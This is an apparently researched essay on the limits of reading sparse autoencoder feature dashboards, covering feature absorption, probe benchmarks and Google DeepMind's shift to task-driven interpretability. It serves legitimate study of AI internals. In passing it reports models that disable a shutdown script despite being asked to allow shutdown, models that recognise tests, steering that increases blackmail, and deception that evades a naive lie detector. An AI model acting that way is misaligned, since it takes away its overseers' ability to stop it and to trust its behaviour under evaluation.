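- People confuse what they know with what they can see in front of them. A reader with twenty bridge passages on the screen doesn't have to remember or predict anything.
- People who grasp what something is for assume that they also know how it works. A label describes what a feature responds to, which is a long way from knowing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it.
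- An explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily tell whether theirs is finished. Nothing on a dashboard marks a label as complete.
- People rarely have to write explanations out, so they have few past failures to learn from. Someone who browses can go on to the next page without writing anything.

The original experiments were about household devices, so applying this to dashboards is an inference. Ylikoski argues that scientists are at least as prone to false understanding as anyone else, because they have the same minds and, unlike the participants in the experiments, can't look up an expert's answer at the end. Training may not protect them either. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study in which people with university degrees overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. An interpretability researcher reading a feature dashboard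 is in much the same position as those graduates.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding grows when people trust the authority of a source or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one. A fluent label written by a capable language model could easily have that effect, even though the model often saw only the same few passages as the reader.

Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. Understanding is an ability that people demonstrate by predicting what will happen, changing it on purpose or explaining it. The sense of understanding is a feeling that, among other things, signals when people can stop looking for more information. It usually works well enough in daily life. On a feature dashboard, however, a clear theme in the first few passages is likely to produce the feeling straight away, so readers stop when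 they should be looking for evidence against their interpretation.

### Feature absorption

The problems so far come from the reader or the choice of texts, but feature absorption comes from the SAE itself and would affect even someone who read every example perfectly. A feature that seems to track a general concept fails to fire in some cases that the concept clearly covers, because a more specific feature fires instead.

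The standard example is a feature for words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE with 16,000 features on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where feature 6510 seems to detect these words. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe trained on that layer's activity classifies it as starting with S. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fires instead.

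Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model was using feature 1085 to get the first letter. They compared its direction with the probe's direction for "starts with S" using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short", feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly as 6510 does, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the model's activity. Deleting it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than deleting any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect. So the model's information that "short" starts with S was in a feature that anyone would label "short".

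SAEs learn to do this because it makes the training loss smaller. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for everything else about the word "short", each of length one and at right angles to the other. The model's activity on "short" is then $p + c$. An SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

| | Features that fire on "short" | Total strength | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
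| Separate features | $p$ at strength 1, $c$ at strength 1 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorption | $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | about 1.41 | about $1.41\lambda$ |

Both give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The general feature also has to switch off for "short", which it can do simply by reading the activity with the weights $p - c$. An ordinary word starting with S then gives $1$, while "short" gives $1 - 1 = 0$. On a dashboard the feature still looks like a detector for S.

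Absorption happens because one concept always comes with the other, as every instance of "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Many meaningful concepts are related this way, since every spaniel is a dog and every threat to reveal a secret is a threat.

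Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general feature into narrower ones. In one Gemma SAE, the letter L has one feature for upper case and another for lower case. Someone reading both dashboards can see the split and combine the two features. With absorption, the missing cases can seem arbitrary, and the general feature's dashboard doesn't show which other features cover them.

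Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. This is a problem for people who browse, because wider SAEs also contain the specific features that are the most fun to find. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test counts a case only if the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly replaces it. The test also depends on thresholds the researchers chose by looking at the data, and it doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a different token.

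Researchers still test for absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes it as a measure and gives the example of an S feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a different kind of dictionary, compares it with ordinary SAEs on the first-letter test, and adds a version of the test for families of concepts.

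First-letter features are easy to check because spelling gives the right answer for every word, but nobody has a similar list for deception. If a feature labelled "deception" had the same kind of gap, a reader could find it only by thinking of the particular kind of lie that a narrower feature had absorbed. Chanin and colleagues say this matters most where someone needs to be sure that a feature fully tracks a behaviour, and they conclude that SAE features may be inherently unreliable as classifiers.

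### Can careful readers avoid these mistakes?

A defender of browsing can accept all of this but blame careless reading, since each fault has a check. A reader can sample firings of every strength instead of only the strongest, run the feature on a second collection of text, pick features at random, and type in cases that the label should cover. Good researchers already do some of this. Bricken and colleagues, for example, measured their Arabic feature at every strength. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using more datasets and doesn't advise against reading examples. Even the work on absorption used Neuronpedia's dashboards to show what particular features respond to.

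Defenders can also object that critics use the word "illusion" too freely. No label has perfect precision and sensitivity, so if every imperfect label is an illusion, the criticism applies to all labels and can't separate good ones from bad. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) similarly argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete. He thinks scientists can deal with this by treating explanations as provisional and using tools such as preregistration, which means writing down a prediction before collecting the data. For a feature, that would mean writing the label and a list of texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature before running the model on any of them.

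A dispute over another interpretability method shows that accusations of illusion can be mistaken. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that a way of finding meaningful directions by intervening on a model's activity could produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions under that definition. They also thought the examples seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Although the reply isn't about dashboards, it means that a critic of a particular label should say what a good label would have predicted and show that this one fails to predict it.

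Testing a feature properly would probably remove most of these mistakes, but this does little to defend browsing, which is attractive mainly for its speed. Spending ten minutes on each feature instead of one would increase the time needed to read the Gemma dictionary from 270 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. In practice a reader will check only a few features, and will tend to choose the ones that already seem doubtful. A misleading feature with a clear theme gives a sense of understanding and raises no doubts, so it will tend to go unchecked.

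The harm a wrong label does depends on why someone is browsing. Someone looking for hypotheses wastes one test, but someone trying to develop judgement is harmed more, because their intuition comes from all the pages they read, including the hundreds they never checked. Checking for missed cases also requires a list of texts that the label should cover. A reader who has written that list has a question and a test of success, so their browsing is no longer open-ended.

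## Why some teams moved to task-driven work

Checking a feature's label against a list of texts shows whether the label is right. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind came to think this wasn't enough, because a correct label may still have no practical use. In 2025 the team tested SAE features on a practical task, found that a simpler method did better, and changed its approach.

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first mostly trying to make the reconstructions more accurate while keeping the number of active features low. The scores improved. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but nobody knew what a researcher could do with an SAE whose error was slightly smaller than the last one's. In a talk about the team, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

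Reading features didn't settle the matter either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for the team in spring 2025, said that features clearly have far more structure than chance would produce, but that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, some of the features that activate have no clear explanation. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so the team couldn't check a dictionary against the right answer. They decided to test it on a task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs are eventually going to help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already let researchers do something they can't easily do otherwise.

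### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a user is asking for something harmful. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe, which they called a dense probe, uses every number in the model's activity, so it has many chances to pick up accidental regularities in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer such chances, so it should cope better with unfamiliar data.

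They worked on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from other sources. They hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to break its rules, and reworded some harmful-looking prompts to make the request innocent. The unfamiliar set used kinds of jailbreak and rewording that weren't in the probes' training data.

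Smith and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts from the same sources. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data.

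They worried that the comparison was unfair, because the SAEs had learned their features from ordinary text and the task was about conversations. So they trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better.

They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the model's own activity. It lost about 0.002 on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it lost 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the further-trained one. The SAE therefore discards some of the information about harmful intent, and someone who read every dashboard in the dictionary wouldn't have found that information.

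Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental regularities may also have features as clean as the real ones, in which case using only a few features wouldn't keep them out. The researchers were also no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, so the result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears.

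The researchers did get one clear benefit from the features. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and then trained all the probes on the cleaned data.

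The dense probe's near-perfect score is therefore partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues say that with linear probes alone, they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read through the data by hand. However, they think simpler methods could plausibly have found the problem given more time. The researchers began with a question and a ranked list of features, so this was more like looking something up than browsing.

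### The same test on 113 datasets

A poor result on one task could be bad luck, so a test across many tasks is more informative. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and the harmful-request experiment, so the two results aren't fully independent. But both come from researchers who had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to hope for a better outcome.

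Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to existing methods. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing on validation data matters because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score makes SAEs look better than they are.

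With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tested harder conditions, where they expected a few meaningful features to help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The researchers also changed the kind of text in eight datasets, for example by translating it, and the SAE probes often did worse on these than ordinary logistic regression.

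One of the translated datasets shows how a reasonable label can mislead. The task was to spot the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. The feature scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. Someone who saw only English examples would have had no reason to doubt the label.

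Labels could also hide relevant features. One feature separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so someone searching for Italy by label would have missed it.

#### Early successes that faded

Several results looked good for SAEs at first. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature that fires on ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and the sentences often did look wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. This was a real discovery about the dataset, but they later found that plain logistic regression flagged the same kind of sentences.

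In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that fires mainly on full stops scored 0.82 at telling the two apart, because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Again, the researchers found they could have learned this without an SAE. When they ran their ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

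Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with an earlier Anthropic result, in which SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Those SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of only its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share where SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. After they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, that share fell to 8.7%, or about five datasets.

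One paper acknowledges that in its own analysis "initial conclusions favoring SAE interpretability were later overturned when proper baselines were considered". A person browsing feature dashboards has no baseline, so if they find something true and interesting, they can't tell from the dashboard whether a simple classifier would also have found it in an afternoon.

The features still had some advantages over classifiers. On the mislabelled grammar sentences, the single feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did, presumably because the feature hadn't learned from the wrong labels. Neuronpedia already has tools for labelling and viewing features, while the researchers had to set up the equivalent for a classifier themselves. A classifier also gives only one overall direction, while an SAE can separate several independent patterns in the same data. Kantamneni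 and colleagues describe their study as one data point and note that even the model's true features might help only a little with this kind of task.

### What Google DeepMind gave up

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but said those results alone weren't enough to make them change course. They were also influenced by other researchers' poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. The few successes with proper comparisons mostly came from narrow settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing uses for them.

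Google DeepMind's team gave lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs for the time being and turned to other interpretability topics, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that reason in writing. It said that SAEs weren't useless, that it would keep them as a tool, and that it might return to them if someone made progress on their main faults. It also speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) overstates the decision, saying that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability.

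Google DeepMind made a larger change in its December 2025 *Pragmatic Vision*. The team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, which had guided its earlier work, and called it one bet among several that others might still make. The team still values SAEs for discovery and allows open-ended exploration, but it no longer accepts the results without a test.

### Rules for exploring

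The *Pragmatic Vision* is built around proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet work on directly. Google DeepMind calls that goal the North Star. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, the proxy task might be to remove that behaviour from a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. By this standard, more accurate SAE reconstruction is a poor proxy task, because it's unclear what anyone should conclude from it.

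Focused projects start with a task. In exploratory projects, which include any browsing, researchers look for a task when the two-week limit runs out, and they may choose one that fits what they found. Google DeepMind also suggests stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is, and talking at the end to someone outside the project. At one minute per dashboard, a researcher could view about 4,800 dashboards in two working weeks, or 29% of the small Gemma dictionary. At ten minutes each, which leaves time for some checking, the total is about 480.

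A project on reasoning models by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin is an example of how this can work. They compared a reasoning-trained model with its original version, word by word, and found that they differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. When they wrote "Wait" for the original model, it reconsidered fairly well, so perhaps training had mainly taught the model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the original model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They couldn't have planned this test at the start, because the idea for it came from comparing the two models.

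The team has also tried exploring without a goal. It read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some strange things, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading". But the team reports that this work was much less productive until it had a goal. This is the team's own impression of one project, though it is one of the few direct comparisons available.

#### Why a dashboard is weaker evidence

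Google DeepMind asks that the final test not rest purely on interpretability concepts. For example, one researcher might report that a feature has a causal effect and that its dashboard suggests it represents evaluation awareness. Another might make a steering vector from prompts about evaluations and report that steering with it increases blackmail. Google DeepMind considers the second report better evidence.

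The first claim depends on the label, so a reader has to trust somebody's impression of a page of examples, which may be wrong in any of the ways that affect dashboards. The causal effect adds little support, since deleting almost any active feature changes something. The second claim is about how often a model blackmails people. Anyone can count that without knowing what an SAE is, and the claim could have turned out false. A researcher can still misinterpret the result, because a steering vector may carry more than the concept it came from, and the team says to check for this.

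This rule still allows dashboards. A researcher can get an idea from one and use it to predict something about the model's behaviour. If the prediction holds, it no longer matters how persuasive the dashboard was.

#### The model that wouldn't shut down

Google DeepMind also asks researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading what the model writes, and to use complicated ones only when these fail. Its main example is an investigation of models that resist being turned off.

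In the experiment, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal, requesting them one at a time. A message warns that the computer will shut down before the model has finished them all. The model can see the shutdown script and sometimes disables it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This behaviour looks like self-preservation.

The team wanted to know whether that was the right explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Examining the internals of a model that size is expensive, so the researchers started by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it appeared confused about which to put first. Sometimes it prioritized the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation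 without examining any features.

The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind guesses that models trained for coding may treat the script as a puzzle, but it can't examine those models.

The researchers had also begun with open-ended reading, but they read the model's reasoning about the behaviour they wanted to explain, which took little time. Browsing features for the same purpose makes sense only if you expect the written reasoning to leave something out. That expectation is sometimes realistic, as when Anthropic's researchers suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might recognise tests without mentioning them.

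### Can anyone plan a discovery?

The most common objection to task-driven work is that people can't plan breakthroughs. In a comment on the *Pragmatic Vision*, Richard argued that researchers who keep asking how their work will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steer away from the most important science. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them.

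Google DeepMind expected this objection and partly agrees with it. The team says that undirected work may produce the most important insights, that its members disagree about how much to prioritise it, and that some of the field should do it. But it thinks the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy this kind of work most. It also says that the two-week limit can just be a time to check in, and that a researcher who still has ideas can then continue. Its main advice is stricter, allowing only one extension if no proxy task has turned up.

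Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the spring post on SAEs, replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Richard answered that most of his complaint was about other areas of AI safety, and that mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas that seem robustly good to him. Newton and Darwin are also selected examples, because people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing are mostly forgotten. The examples show that undirected work can succeed, but not how often it does.

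Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case with the telescope. In 1600 Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, a practical product that changed many lives. In 1609 Galileo used their glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could pick out ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and that researchers should try to find out what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use.

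A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay, adding that he didn't mean people should spend their days on random musings. In the revised version, Galileo had a question but no plan, which is closer to how Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic than to opening random dashboards.

The senators could wait a few hours and see whether the ship in the telescope arrived, so they had reason to trust the telescope before anyone used it to look at things they couldn't check. The harmful-request experiment tested SAEs in a similar way, and they did worse than a simpler method. Researchers can still use SAEs to explore the unknown, but they have less reason to trust what they find.

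### Do measurements crowd out understanding?

Another criticism is that the new rules will gradually stop people from trying to understand models at all. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for learning something true about a model and one for improving a number that matters for safety. A project can in principle score on either, but yogesh argues that improvement in a number is so much easier to see that it becomes the only thing that counts. Interpretability researchers then have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against people who don't, and their projects survive only if they beat a simple method, whether or not anyone learned anything.

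yogesh gives the example of a 2026 Anthropic method that trains Claude to translate a model's activity into readable text. Anthropic warns that the translation may describe things that aren't in the activity. yogesh takes this to mean that the method may fail both to explain how the model works and to monitor it reliably. The example doesn't show much about Google DeepMind's rules, which Anthropic wasn't following, but automatic feature labels can also describe things that aren't in a model's activity.

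Google DeepMind's post, published before this criticism, partly answers it. A proxy task can itself be about understanding, as in a study where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. A correct prediction can also be enough, and the team thinks that when a project aims to understand something, it matters less whether another method would have reached the same result. But the team also says that most of interpretability's contributions to safety so far are about which methods work, because findings about one current model seldom carry over directly to future ones. It considers comparisons with simple baselines crucial for work on methods, so most projects would still face the competition that worries yogesh.

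Researchers may also get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the shift, calls this the main danger in it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could stop reflecting progress toward the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

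### The complaint that it came too late

Dan Hendrycks thinks Google DeepMind was right to change course and should have done so years earlier. In a comment on the December post, he thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since most people "pivot quietly". He said he had been sceptical for years and had therefore left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He thinks the outcome was entirely foreseeable and that the field deferred too much to its leading figures.

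The team concedes that it made significant tactical errors with SAEs and would have progressed faster with proxy tasks, and it credits Shah with having been right about many of these points long before. But it says the work it now recommends has only recently become possible, because earlier models rarely showed behaviour such as recognising that they were being tested. That is a fair explanation for the December programme, but not for the delay over SAEs. The harmful-request experiment needed a chat model, some public datasets and a set of SAEs, all of which existed in 2024.

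They also disagree about what interpretability has achieved. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it has failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. Google DeepMind lists partial successes, such as finding that models plan ahead and tracing some of the causes of deceptive behaviour. But it complains that researchers got these results from an incomplete understanding, and that complete understanding still seems far away.

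### Who still works on SAEs

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a team that shifted, and Anthropic of one that didn't. A month after the spring announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more interpretability research. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track to something like an MRI scan for AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was still developing SAEs and described them as a valuable tool for studying behaviour that matters for safety.

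Anthropic describes using SAEs in a way that is closer to lookup than to browsing. Its researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, find the features that were active, and pick out the important ones to investigate. They may then use those features to watch for the same behavior in other transcripts. This is similar to the investigative use that Google DeepMind still recommends. The two teams mostly differ on how much effort to put into improving SAEs.

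Anthropic reports that the method is unwieldy because an SAE gives a separate list of features for every token. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations or more, many of them about things like syntax. In the June update, Kevin Der and others in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained an SAE on a small Qwen model's activity, averaged over each turn of a conversation. In one conversation, the model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

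When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which features described a turn more completely, it preferred the new ones 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones and 95% with the old ones. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The update doesn't report how either kind of SAE compares with asking a language model to read the conversation, which is the comparison Google DeepMind would want first.

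Other researchers have also continued to improve or apply SAEs, as in the 2026 papers on subspace-aware dictionaries and on features in mixture-of-experts models. Even Google DeepMind released more public dictionaries after its change of priorities, publishing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, three weeks after the *Pragmatic Vision*.

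## Whether readings of a dashboard survive testing

Researchers have tested the usual readings of feature dashboards in two ways. Some check whether a feature fires where its label predicts and whether turning it up has the expected effect. Others run the same methods on networks or dictionaries that have learned little or nothing, to see whether readable features appear anyway. A reading can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a feature labeled "Monday" might fire only on that word, but a model with random weights might have a feature exactly like it.

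### Does the label fit the feature?

#### How labels get their scores

In simulation, the original method of scoring labels, from 2023, a language model acts as a judge and predicts from the label how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the real strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that take less, in which the judge only sorts examples. In detection, the judge picks out the passages where the feature fires. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.

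Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of detection. They gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of a feature's strongest passages and asked for a short label. A second copy of the model then saw the label and 100 new passages. Half of them activated the feature at various strengths, and the other half were random passages that didn't. The score is the share of the 100 that the judge gets right. If the judge applies the label perfectly, that works out as

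$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + N)$$

where $P$ is the share of the activating passages that fit the label and $N$ is the share of the other passages that don't fit it.

$P$ depends on which firings the test includes. The label in the invented bridge example fit 30% of the feature's firings but all of the strongest ones. It would score 100% on a test that used only the strongest firings and 65% on one that sampled firings at random, where guessing scores 50%. Korznikov and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by including weaker firings. Other researchers still rely on the strongest firings. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation to image models, and its judge saw five of the images that activated a feature most strongly and five random ones. The size of the error depends on how quickly a feature loses its meaning at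 lower strengths, where Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature lost most of its meaning.

$N$ is close to 100% for almost any specific label, because random passages are rarely about the concept. If one passage in 1,000 is about sailing and a "sailing" feature misses half of them, the misses lower the score by about 0.025 percentage points. So a feature can score high while missing much of what its label describes.

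Averaging scores over features adds another distortion, because it counts each feature once, however often it fires. Suppose a dictionary has 950 clear features that each fire on one token in 10,000, and 50 unclear ones that each fire on one token in ten. If the clear features score 0.95 and the unclear ones 0.55, the average is 0.93, but about 98% of the firings on a typical token come from the unclear features. Smith and colleagues saw something like this when they typed arbitrary sentences into Neuronpedia and got features they couldn't explain. A button that opens a random feature has the same bias as the average, so people who browse that way will see a larger share of clear features than people who start from a text. Reporting a second average, weighted by how often each feature fires, would show the difference.

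Different scores may not agree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their adapted label score against a user study, then compared it with the standard measures for image SAEs, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. The standard measures didn't correlate with the label score or with each other. This result may not carry over to text.

A score of 0.9 on a dashboard therefore mostly means that the label distinguishes some of the feature's firings from random text. A careful reader can do better by choosing which firings to look at and writing difficult test cases.

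#### Whether features fire on new examples

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested something ordinary label scores leave out, which is whether a feature also activates on new texts similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, the study collected 15 short snippets that activated it, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger ones. GPT-4.1 mini was shown the snippets and asked to write ten new texts of the same kind, and the study counted how many activated the feature. The model wasn't shown the feature's label, because a low count could then have been due to a bad label rather than a feature that misses relevant texts. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

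The study started with 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It dropped those with too few examples and those that stopped firing when the examples were cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these fired reliably on new texts that closely resembled their own examples. Among the 1,347 that looked clearest, with labels that scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

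To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad examples, a group that included one of the researchers rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They called 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The raters also recognised the texts written for other features.

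Larger dictionaries did worse in all seven SAE designs tested, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption also gets worse as dictionaries grow.

These numbers are fairly good news for people who read dashboards, since most clear features passed. But the filtering removed 79% of the sample, including rare features and features that need a long context, and these may matter most to someone looking for something surprising. The test was also easy because the new texts closely imitated a feature's own examples, while a label such as "harmful requests" covers many cases that look nothing like them.

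A reader could catch most of the failures by testing features on new texts by hand. If a feature fires on only half of the relevant texts, the chance that it fires on five new ones in a row is about 3%, and for ten it is about 0.1%. A single miss shouldn't be enough to reject a label, though, because a feature that fires on 90% of relevant texts will still miss at least one of ten about 65% of the time.

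#### Whether readable features are better for steering

A feature could match its label and still be of little use for changing the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how well automatic labels predicted each SAE's features. Then they turned up 100 labelled features from each SAE while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the labelled concept ($C$), whether it followed the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

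$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a feature that puts the right concept into an answer but makes the answer unreadable scores zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs in pairs to see whether the one with better labels also steered better. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Tau was 0.298, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. It was highest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for some of the less sparse ones, though those negative estimates are too noisy to distinguish from zero.

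Many features hardly steer the model at all, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these might be obscuring a stronger link between readable labels and good steering. They selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word when turned up, which improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. But among these features the link disappeared, and in some cases became negative.

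This result is a problem for anyone who uses label scores to choose an SAE for steering. It is weaker evidence about individual readings, because Wang and colleagues compared whole dictionaries, and a dictionary with good labels can still contain many features that steer badly. A low steering score also doesn't prove a label wrong, because the label describes the texts that activate a feature, while steering tests how turning the feature up changes the model's output.

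Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that labels based on top examples are only correlational, because they describe the contexts in which a feature appears and don't show what would change without it. For each feature, they checked whether the words its input weights recognise formed a coherent group, and did the same for the words its output weights promote.

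In the two Gemma 2 models Liu and Deng studied, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. The early features tended instead to respond to coherent groups of input words. The percentages depend on Liu and Deng's choice of cut-offs, but the pattern across layers held when they varied it. A reader who looks only at the promoted words of an early Llama feature will probably see noise, even if the feature has a clear function.

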